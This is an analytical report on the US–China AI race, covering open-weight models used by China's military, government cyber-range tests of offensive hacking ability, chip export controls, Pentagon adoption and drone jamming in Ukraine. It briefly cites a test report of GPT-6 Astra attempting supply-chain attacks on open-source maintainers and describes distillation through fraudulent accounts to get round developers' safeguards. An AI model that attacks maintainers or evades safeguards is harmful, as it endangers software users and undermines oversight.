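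In 2023 there were fewer good Chinese alternatives, and restricting Llama might have achieved more. PLA projects may also have continued to use American weights since then. McFaul and Bresnick mention a May 2025 request from a PLA laboratory for chips to run "DeepSeek-70B". The 70-billion-parameter model in DeepSeek's R1 family is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek retrained on R1's answers, so the laboratory probably wanted to run a modified Llama model. The request also included a Qwen model, which the laboratory could have used instead, but it evidently saw some use in both.

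William Hannas, an analyst at CSET, thought in 2024 that keeping China away from this technology was hopeless because, he told Reuters, leading Chinese and American scientists collaborated too much. His point concerns AI research in general. Even if the ideas spread, a company can still delay a rival by keeping its weights secret. CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far they trail. By that standard, a short delay may be worth little, since the PLA does not need the world's best model to translate documents or sort intelligence reports.

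Restriction also has drawbacks. The House committees found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because these were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as frontier models. They also found that the United States had no competitive alternative, and recommended building one. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). American forces could also use American open models where they cannot reach a data centre.

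An American open model good enough to win customers back from Kimi or Qwen would also be good enough to interest the PLA. Chinese developers could distil from it without fraudulent accounts, which would undo part of the autumn crackdown. If the model only matched the best Chinese open one, the PLA would gain little. A model further ahead would attract more customers, but it would also save the PLA more months of waiting for Chinese models to catch up.

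## Cyberattack skills: from an American model to an open Chinese one

The PLA's procurement notices show that it wants open-weight models for cyberattacks, but they don't show how well such models can carry out an attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this directly by testing models on cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

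### From first American success to first Chinese success

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6 from February, averaged 16.

Anthropic's lead over its American competitors lasted only weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The Decoder reported that by then a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10.

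Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. A week later AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment in which K3 completed The Last Ones once in 10 attempts. The lag between the first American success and the first Chinese one was therefore 100 days, counting from announcement to announcement, or 111 days counting to 27 July, the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights. The lag to 16 July was 142 days if counted from 24 February, when Anthropic's employees first had a version of Mythos Preview, though that early version may not have been able to complete the range. For the Chinese government, 16 July is probably the better end date, because it could have asked Moonshot for access before the weights were public.

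### Why reliable use took longer

K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The two most reliable American models completed the range in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, the difference between K3's one success and Mythos Preview's original three could easily be luck. The difference between K3's one and the best model's seven is probably real. If two equally good models had eight successes between them in 20 attempts, the chance that a particular one of them had at most one success would be only about 1 per cent.

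As on other long tasks, small differences in reliability at each step lead to large differences in how often a model finishes. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attack, a model that finishes 10 per cent of its attempts would succeed at each step about 93 per cent of the time (0.93^32 ≈ 0.1), and a model that finishes 65 per cent would succeed at each step about 98.7 per cent of the time.

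An attacker can make up for some of this by trying again. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, ten independent attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10), about the same as a single attempt with the best American models. Repeated attempts can also be cheap. AISI put the cost of a full-length run at roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But a failed attempt on a real network may alert its owner. A success rate of one in ten is enough for a criminal who tries thousands of companies, but probably not for a military that must disable a particular network on the first day of a war.

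K3 was further behind at turning a known flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests this on 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24, while the leading American models averaged 76. These scores include credit for partial progress. K3 never reached the most severe outcome, in which the attacker can take control of the target, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, or about 49 per cent. With so few tasks, K3's true rate of reaching it could still be as high as about 7 per cent, but that is far below the American rate. Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 100 per cent on the benchmark.

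The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible explanation for the gap. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so if Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, those answers would have contained plenty of programming but little about attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they measured skills that distillation could hardly have copied.

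This probably explains only part of the gap, because a model can pick up much of its cyber skill from general programming. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, saying it did not want to release weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without such measures. It still did better than K3.

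Moonshot's result also means that the company has a more capable version internally. The PLA might be able to get that version, so tests of the public weights may understate the capabilities available to the PLA. In October China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware, but export controls would not keep that technology from China's own forces.

### Narrow tasks and long attacks

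*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a broader AISI study published shortly before its K3 results, estimates that the best open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, and a smaller number of cyber ranges that require a model to carry out a whole attack.

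| Test | Chinese model | American model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| The Last Ones, average progress | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones, average progress | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | None tested; worse than Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | More than 7 months |
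| The Last Ones, average progress | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 5 months |
| The Last Ones, first success | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 100 days |

The last two rows compare K3 with AISI's April results. K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 of Opus 4.6, which came out about five months earlier. K3 therefore lagged by about five months in typical performance and by little more than three in its best attempt. The headline range of 4 to 7 months is for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI had tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro was further behind on long attacks.

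AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, favours an explanation closer to the second. He wrote in *Import AI 465* that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. Distillation could produce the same pattern, because it transfers skill at long tasks poorly.

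### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones is much easier than most networks a military would want to attack. Nobody defends it, it has no defensive software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI built in a route to full control and gave the models access to the network at the start. AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access and told it to. The 100 days are the copying lag for that skill, and using it in a military operation would add fielding time.

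AISI has since built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, describes one with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack path. Both models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that successful runs by GPT-6 Astra cost a median of $429 and took a median of 42.6 hours. The medians for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, were $168 and 15.4 hours.

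Zero Energy is still not a fully defended network. Its computers had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reported that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

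Irregular's results again show that short tests reveal little about long attacks. On its separate network-attack tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 94 per cent, yet only Astra could solve Zero Energy. American models have moved well past the skill that K3 matched in July, so they still lead in cyberattack even though one window has closed.

### What defenders did with the head start

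In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, rather than putting it on general sale. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants, including organisations in power, water and healthcare. The company expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. K3 first succeeded on The Last Ones six weeks after that announcement, though on ExploitBench it was clearly not yet in Mythos Preview's class.

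The partners found flaws very quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports more than 10,000 serious flaws after a month. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July. The second figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact was at least five times higher.

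Repairs went well where an organisation controlled its own code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

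The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of these numbers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he objected that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's range results do not settle that point, because carrying out a long attack is a different skill from finding flaws.

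Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has since followed Anthropic's public ledger of findings. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the ledger listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes on 2 November, only 15 more fixes than on 8 September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported 217 as the total for the whole project, which is almost certainly too low. The ledger opened in May with 23,019 findings, exactly the number Anthropic gave for its own scan of open-source projects, so it apparently leaves out what partners fixed in their own products. Garrity had also traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

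Anthropic's latest patching figures are better but still low. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that 629 of 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, or about one in eight, had confirmed patches by the end of November. Without a total for the partners' repairs, nobody outside the project can say how much safer the head start made the world's software.

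The usual timetable for fixing flaws was also too slow for a lead this short. Researchers conventionally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A maker that heard from Anthropic on 22 May therefore had until 20 August, more than a month after Moonshot announced K3. Users still have to install the patch once it is released. Anthropic plans to cut the period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027.

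Garrity found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 flaws, and he doubts that the rest were ever very dangerous. He may be right, but his count would not include a flaw that a government had discovered and was saving for a war, and a government would have good reason to save one because using it would risk exposing it.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in late September, months after Glasswing's launch, software makers were issuing patches at record rates and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed lower costs for attackers largely to widely available hacking software, combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. *UK cyber agency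 seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. Glasswing had concentrated on finding unknown flaws, so fixing every flaw it found would have done little against these attacks. Organisations could have prevented many of them with security measures they knew about before Mythos existed.

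## Chip controls and early military access: attempts to lengthen the American lead

Project Glasswing gave software makers a head start of about three months, which was too short for many of them to repair their products. The American government has tried both to lengthen such leads and to make better use of them. Its export controls on AI chips are meant to slow Chinese developers, which would add to the copying lag. A Pentagon directive of January 2026 requires the armed forces to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, which would cut their fielding time. A month added to the copying lag lengthens the window of advantage as much as a month cut from fielding time, unless a countermeasure closes the window first.

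### Why compute resembles older hardware

Compute is the part of AI most like the jet engines and enriched uranium of earlier arms races, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which few companies can make. In a Modern War Institute article, Dotterrer compares a training method to a recipe and compute to the kitchen. Officials can also trace advanced chips, because nearly all of them pass through packaging plants in Taiwan and leave customs records.

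Unlike uranium, chips can be used remotely. An engineer in Beijing can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet, so China can benefit from chips that never cross its border.

Epoch AI estimates from customs records and data on Chinese production that, since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, adds that the American share of new compute reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number. If those chips supply only 10 per cent of the computing power, the average chip there is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

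Other estimates differ because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* measures ownership and puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. The computer scientist Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, puts China's share of high-end capacity at 15 per cent. The highest figure is from Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who is quoted by Li (2026) in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*. Wu put China's share at 21 per cent and the United States' at 46 per cent, but he was speaking of computing capacity in general, so his figure is weak evidence about AI chips.

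Ten per cent is probably the best estimate for AI chips inside China, but it may well be too low as a measure of what Chinese developers can use. A count by location assigns a chip that Alibaba rents in Malaysia to Malaysia, and customs records don't reliably capture smuggled chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) similarly warned that its figures for Chinese computing clusters cover only verified systems and are lower bounds.

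### The controls since October 2022

The United States began restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2019 and added controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that the new version extended the equipment controls to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes. From November 2023, sellers also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country.

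In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, which left sellers unsure which older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies may have used the confusion to buy Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newer generation, through subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not confirm until 31 May 2026 that the 2023 requirement had applied all along, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

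Meanwhile the administration had deliberately loosened the controls. In December 2025 it allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind Blackwell, to approved Chinese customers. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes the rule that followed on 15 January 2026. BIS would judge applications case by case instead of presuming refusal, provided that American buyers had enough chips, an American laboratory had tested the exported ones and the seller had checked who would use them remotely. Dotterrer thought the loosening significantly eroded the American advantage, because 18 of the world's 20 largest clusters then mainly used chips of the H200's generation. So far it has mattered less than he feared. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about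 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November.

The latest change, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, covers rented chips. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a lot of compute to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop Chinese companies from getting round the existing controls through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s, far too few to train a frontier model.

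The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so few of the effects can have appeared yet.

### Whether the controls lengthen the gap

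The best evidence that American restrictions could lengthen the country's lead comes from unnamed people familiar with two Chinese developers, cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, partly because American companies had got better at preventing distillation. The new chip rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

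Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases would lengthen its average lag but not double it. Suppose that each new Moonshot model equals the best American model of 3 months earlier, and that American models improve steadily. With a release every 6 months, Moonshot's newest model is 3 months behind at release, 9 months behind just before the next one, and 6 months behind on average. With a release every 12 months, the lag ranges from 3 to 15 months and averages 9. The longer interval alone therefore adds 3 months to the average lag, and a shortage of chips would add more if it also made the models worse.

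The effect on China as a whole would be smaller, because other developers release models between Moonshot's major releases. Moonshot also publishes intermediate versions, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which followed K3 by about three months. It may also have other chips. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings in which Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

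Smuggling and renting have greatly weakened the controls. Grunewald thinks the two together probably supply almost half of China's AI compute. His main example is Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, over three times as many as mainland China has received under the H200 licences. Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. In an audit in late 2025, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the chips. It later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US blacklists Megaspeed* that the Commerce Department nonetheless put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to them.

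A company in Bangkok reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total, which makes this case harder to explain innocently than the previous one.

If Grunewald is right, the controls have had serious gaps for four years, but the new rule also threatens a large part of China's supply. Rented chips are easier to cut off than smuggled ones, because a data centre in Malaysia can be traced through its address and electricity bills, and its operator usually wants to keep buying from Nvidia. Smugglers will ignore the new licence requirements as they ignored the old ones.

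Efficiency gains also weaken the controls. By the estimate Dotterrer uses, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute could match the leader's present level after about 21 months (ln 7 / ln 3 ≈ 1.8 years). Chinese developers have caught up much faster than that, partly because they learn from American models and partly because no single training run uses all of a country's chips. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says its new design makes it as good as models with two or three trillion. But American companies can use efficient designs too, and they have more chips to use them on, so they can keep advancing while followers reach their earlier level.

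China can also get around chip controls by making its own chips, but this is slower. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia full of Huawei's Ascend chips has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. China's electricity supply is an advantage, since a country can partly make up for weak chips by running more of them, but at present China is short of chips rather than power. In 2024 American data centres used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours of electricity and Chinese ones about 140, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link*, a much smaller gap than the one in AI compute.

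Lower spending by Chinese companies also explains part of the compute gap. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Even without export controls, Chinese companies would have bought fewer chips than American ones.

The gap between Chinese and American models has shrunk from its peak of 14 months in May 2024, although chip controls were in force throughout. This is evidence against expecting the controls to produce a lead of years. They may still have helped, because the gap might have closed completely without them. They also probably affect how many copies of a model China can run, the advantage Scharre stresses, more than how soon China gets one.

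### The 30-day directive

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy treats rules as the cause of slow adoption. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* describes a monthly "barrier removal board" that can waive any requirement not set by law, including many for testing, security approval and contracting. The strategy also names seven leading projects, including one to put AI agents into battle management, and gives every military department and command 30 days to propose at least three similar projects.

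The deadline for new models matters because developers replace them every four to six months, according to Elbaum. If the armed forces adopt every release but take time to test and install each one, the model in use is always at least as old as that delay, and it ages further until the next one is ready.

| Time to test and field a model | Age of the model in use, with a release every 4 months | Age of the model in use, with a release every 6 months |
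|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 to 5 months | 1 to 7 months |
| 6 months | 6 to 10 months | 6 to 12 months |
| 12 months | 12 to 16 months | 12 to 18 months |

The best Chinese models trail American ones by roughly three to eight months. A military that takes a year to field each new American model would therefore be using a worse model than Chinese developers had already released.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon has met the 30-day target for any model, but some preparations are in place. By June the Pentagon had agreements with leading developers to run their models on classified networks with no outside connection, according to Elbaum. An executive order had also set up a voluntary arrangement for federal agencies to see certain frontier models up to 30 days before public release. If the armed forces could install a model in that time, they could in principle have it working on the day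 of its release.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute had warned that the target could make the Pentagon dependent on a few suppliers. This dependence became a problem in 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Such disputes limit the value of a 30-day deadline, because the developer of the best model may refuse the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed contracts without the limits that Anthropic had demanded, and both then faced criticism and resignations from their own staff.

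### What AI changed in the war with Iran

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by a former Army aviation officer, is the fullest account of how the American military is adopting AI. It includes figures for Maven, the software that American forces used to find and process targets in Iran. An official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that staff once processed fewer than 100 targets a day, that image-recognition software raised this to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

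American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. That is about 7 per cent of Maven's top processing rate, so target processing was probably no longer limiting the campaign. Aircraft, munitions, commanders' approval and the number of targets worth hitting are likelier limits. If so, a better model would have added few strikes.

Steckler judges that the speed brought no strategic success and did not change how the United States fights. He compares it to the bombing of Vietnam, where the number of sorties was a notoriously poor measure of progress. This is a fair objection to claims that AI has transformed war, but it is a weaker criticism of the software, since a tool can work well in a campaign with a poor strategy.

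Maven also shows that a 30-day deadline is realistic when a language model is being added to a working system, which is far quicker than building one. The Pentagon had been developing Maven since 2017, so the data feeds, trained staff and procedures were in place before Claude was added.

Steckler sorts the obstacles elsewhere into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. His case study is autonomous drones, and some of the obstacles, such as American dependence on Chinese batteries, hardly affect software, but others do. The Navy's surface fleet keeps only a tiny fraction of the data its ships produce, which leaves less for training models. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI update because he was unsure about using the system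 in combat, and an order from headquarters to deploy within 30 days would not remove that kind of doubt.

The Pentagon also has a poor record of meeting deadlines. Its Replicator programme of 2023 promised several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months but had delivered only hundreds by August 2025. Two officials who worked on it blamed bureaucracy. Money had to come through the separate services, a joint committee of those services chose the aircraft, and two offices shared responsibility for the main drone. The LUCAS attack drone project went much better, with the United States as the fast follower, copying Iran's Shahed. The drone's small manufacturer won a contract in summer 2025, and the drone was used in combat against Iran less than a year later.

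Steckler expects a major war with an opponent such as China to reduce most of these obstacles, because political will would speed up research and reviews and build broad support for new tools. He adds that by then it might be too late to retrain units and rewrite their methods. Fielding time in the window formula therefore varies. A peacetime estimate is probably about right for the opening weeks of a war but too long for a war that lasts years.

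### Exclusive access before release

Elbaum proposes giving the armed forces early access to important new models. Pentagon liaison officers would work inside the frontier developers and watch for important new capabilities. When they saw one, the National Security Council could declare it a matter of "strategic overmatch", and the armed forces would have exclusive use of the model for a negotiated period before its public release. During that period, the Pentagon would retrain the model on its own data from the region where it expected to fight. The government would pay developers an "overmatch premium" for the revenue they lost.

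Early military access would lengthen the American lead by delaying distillation, which can't begin until a model is on sale. If Chinese developers had no other way to catch up, three months of exclusive access would add three months to the copying lag, and the window in the earlier hypothetical case would grow from 7 months to 10. The gain would be smaller if they reached the same capability through their own research, which continues whether or not an American company has released anything. Elbaum thinks distillation very likely accounts for a significant part of China's progress. The evidence suggests that it is one cause among several, so three months of exclusive access would probably add less than three months to the lead.

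Elbaum argues that with releases every four to six months, the United States would already be launching its next model by the time a rival had copied the last. This leaves little margin if the Chinese lag is now about three months, as it seems to be for coding. Suppose an American model is released in month 0, a Chinese company matches it in month 3, and the American successor is released in month 4. Without early access, the US armed forces get the successor a month after the Chinese match. With three months' early access, they get it in month 1 and can stay ahead continuously if they test and install it within two months. If they need six months, the successor enters use in month 7, four months after the rival matched the older model. The rival also needs time to field its model, which would shorten or eliminate that gap.

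Two months is not long for testing, and Elbaum himself says the Pentagon's present methods cannot keep up with the pace of updates. He wants automated checks that block any update that breaks something the previous version did reliably. Such checks would catch known kinds of failure quickly, but they are less likely to reveal a new one, such as a model behaving differently when an enemy feeds it false data. The Pentagon made the problem harder in May 2025, when it ordered cuts of nearly 74 per cent to the staff of its testing office and 80 per cent to the budget. Steckler, who also wants faster adoption, argues against cuts like these because troops will not use systems they distrust.

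The direct cost of holding back models might be bearable. A developer with annual revenue of $40 billion that lost a tenth of its sales during a three-month delay would forfeit $1 billion. If three such companies each held back two models a year, the total would be $6 billion, or 0.6 per cent of an American defence budget of roughly $1 trillion. A premium would compensate less well for customers who move to a competitor outside the scheme, or for researchers who leave because they want people to use their work. The scheme would not bind foreign developers.

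A cheaper version would give the military access while developers are still running their own tests. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. Military access during those weeks would have cost Anthropic no sales, but the armed forces would have been using a model that Anthropic had not finished testing. That may be acceptable for installation and trials on a closed network, but such a model would be a poor basis for choosing targets.

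Longer delays would also hold up civilian defenders. Elbaum cites Project Glasswing as proof that companies will agree to staggered releases, but Glasswing gave early access to organisations with software to repair. If the Pentagon had kept Mythos Preview to itself for three months, those organisations would have started looking for flaws in July, the month Moonshot announced Kimi K3.

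## Drones and jamming in Ukraine: a cycle of weeks to months

If a rival can't copy a capability, the window of advantage depends on the countermeasure time, C. The war in Ukraine offers the best evidence on countermeasure times, because Russia and Ukraine have spent years trying to defeat each other's drones. Radios, cables, nets and jet engines have mattered far more than AI in that contest, so it shows how quickly armies counter new weapons but is much weaker evidence of how long a lead in AI lasts.

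### How jamming defeats a drone

The most common attack drone at the front is a small quadcopter carrying an explosive charge. Its pilot steers by watching live video through goggles, which is why soldiers call it a first-person-view (FPV) drone. The drone needs two radio links, a control link that carries the pilot's commands to it and a video link that carries the picture back.

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency of one of these links, so that the receiver can't pick out the real signal. In open air, a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. The ratio of noise to signal at the receiver is therefore

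J / S = (P_j / P_s) × (d_s / d_j)²

where P_j and P_s are the power of the jammer and of the real transmitter, and d_j and d_s are their distances from the receiver. On the control link, the receiver is on the drone. If the pilot is 10 kilometres away and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres away, the noise arrives 400 times as strong as the commands. A jammer on a vehicle thus has its greatest advantage just as the drone closes in. Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler (2026), in *Speed and Risk*, add that the control links use a civilian radio technology whose signals are weak by design.

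The video link is harder to jam because its receiver is beside the pilot, usually much further from the jammer than the drone is. But the video signal weakens as the drone flies away from the pilot, so a powerful jammer can still drown it out. Units in the same sector also often bring down their own side's drones by switching on jammers without coordinating, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia's fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025).

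### From radio control to fibre-optic cable

*Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army's research centre, reports that most FPV drones in 2023 received commands near two frequencies, 868 and 915 megahertz. Because Russian troops knew which frequencies to jam, they could bring down large numbers of Ukrainian drones with portable jammers. The study draws on 38 interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers and with Australian officials and specialists.

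Ukrainian programmers responded with MILELRS and MILBETA, military versions of open-source software for a drone's radio receiver and flight controller. The software encrypted the pilot's commands and could switch channels to avoid jamming. It ran on components soldiers already had, so units could adopt it without waiting for new drones. By spring 2024 it was in wide use. Russia then made the video link its main target. Ukrainian companies have since built video transmitters that use much higher frequencies, and relay drones that let the pilot's station stay further from the jammer. Schwennesen and colleagues report that video jamming is still a problem.

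Russia could have had similar software first. A Russian developer saw the need for an encrypted control link in 2023 and built one, but procurement officials initially ridiculed it. The delay was in adoption, as with Britain's aircraft carriers in Scharre's example.

Drone control frequencies also spread during 2024 and 2025, to anywhere from 300 to 1,200 megahertz. A jammer that spreads the same power over 900 megahertz instead of 50 puts only an eighteenth as much into each megahertz, which cuts its range to about a quarter (1/√18). Armies can make up for this with more jammers, but Molloy found that the front still had too few to cover all these frequencies.

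Some drones send and receive commands and video through a fibre-optic cable instead of by radio, so they cannot be jammed and emit no radio signal to detect. The cable is about as thin as a hair and unwinds from the drone as it flies. On 7 March 2024 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, reported that Russia was using such drones. Molloy writes that Ukrainians had reproduced the technique a week later.

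Guiding weapons by wire was an old idea, used in American anti-tank missiles during the Cold War. One Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company had built a fibre-optic drone in 2022, but that 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. Russian engineers turned to cable partly because the main alternative, AI software that steers the drone when its link fails, was less reliable and needed more expensive hardware.

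Russia first used the new drones in large numbers in its own Kursk region, part of which Ukraine had seized in August 2024. *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (Euromaidan Press, 2024) cites Russian sources that date the first combat use of the main model, the Knyaz Vandal, to 13 August. Within weeks, a Russian governor claimed that it was being used on a large scale (Desmarais, 2024, Euronews).

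Ukrainian forces in Kursk depended on a single supply route, which Russian fiber-optic drones made extremely dangerous. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) reports that Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles than Russia there, a ratio it calls unprecedented. Ukraine withdrew in March 2025. Russia also had guided bombs and North Korean troops in Kursk, according to an article from the think tank CEPA, so the drones were only part of the reason for the withdrawal. But their advantage lasted for months, which was long enough to affect the campaign.

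| Move | Who moved first | Answer | Time to the answer | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming of control links | Russia, before 2024 | Ukrainian software, in wide use by spring 2024 | Unclear, probably months | Software |
| Encrypted links that switch channels | Ukraine, spring 2024 | Russian jamming of video links | Undated, apparently short | Tactics and jammers |
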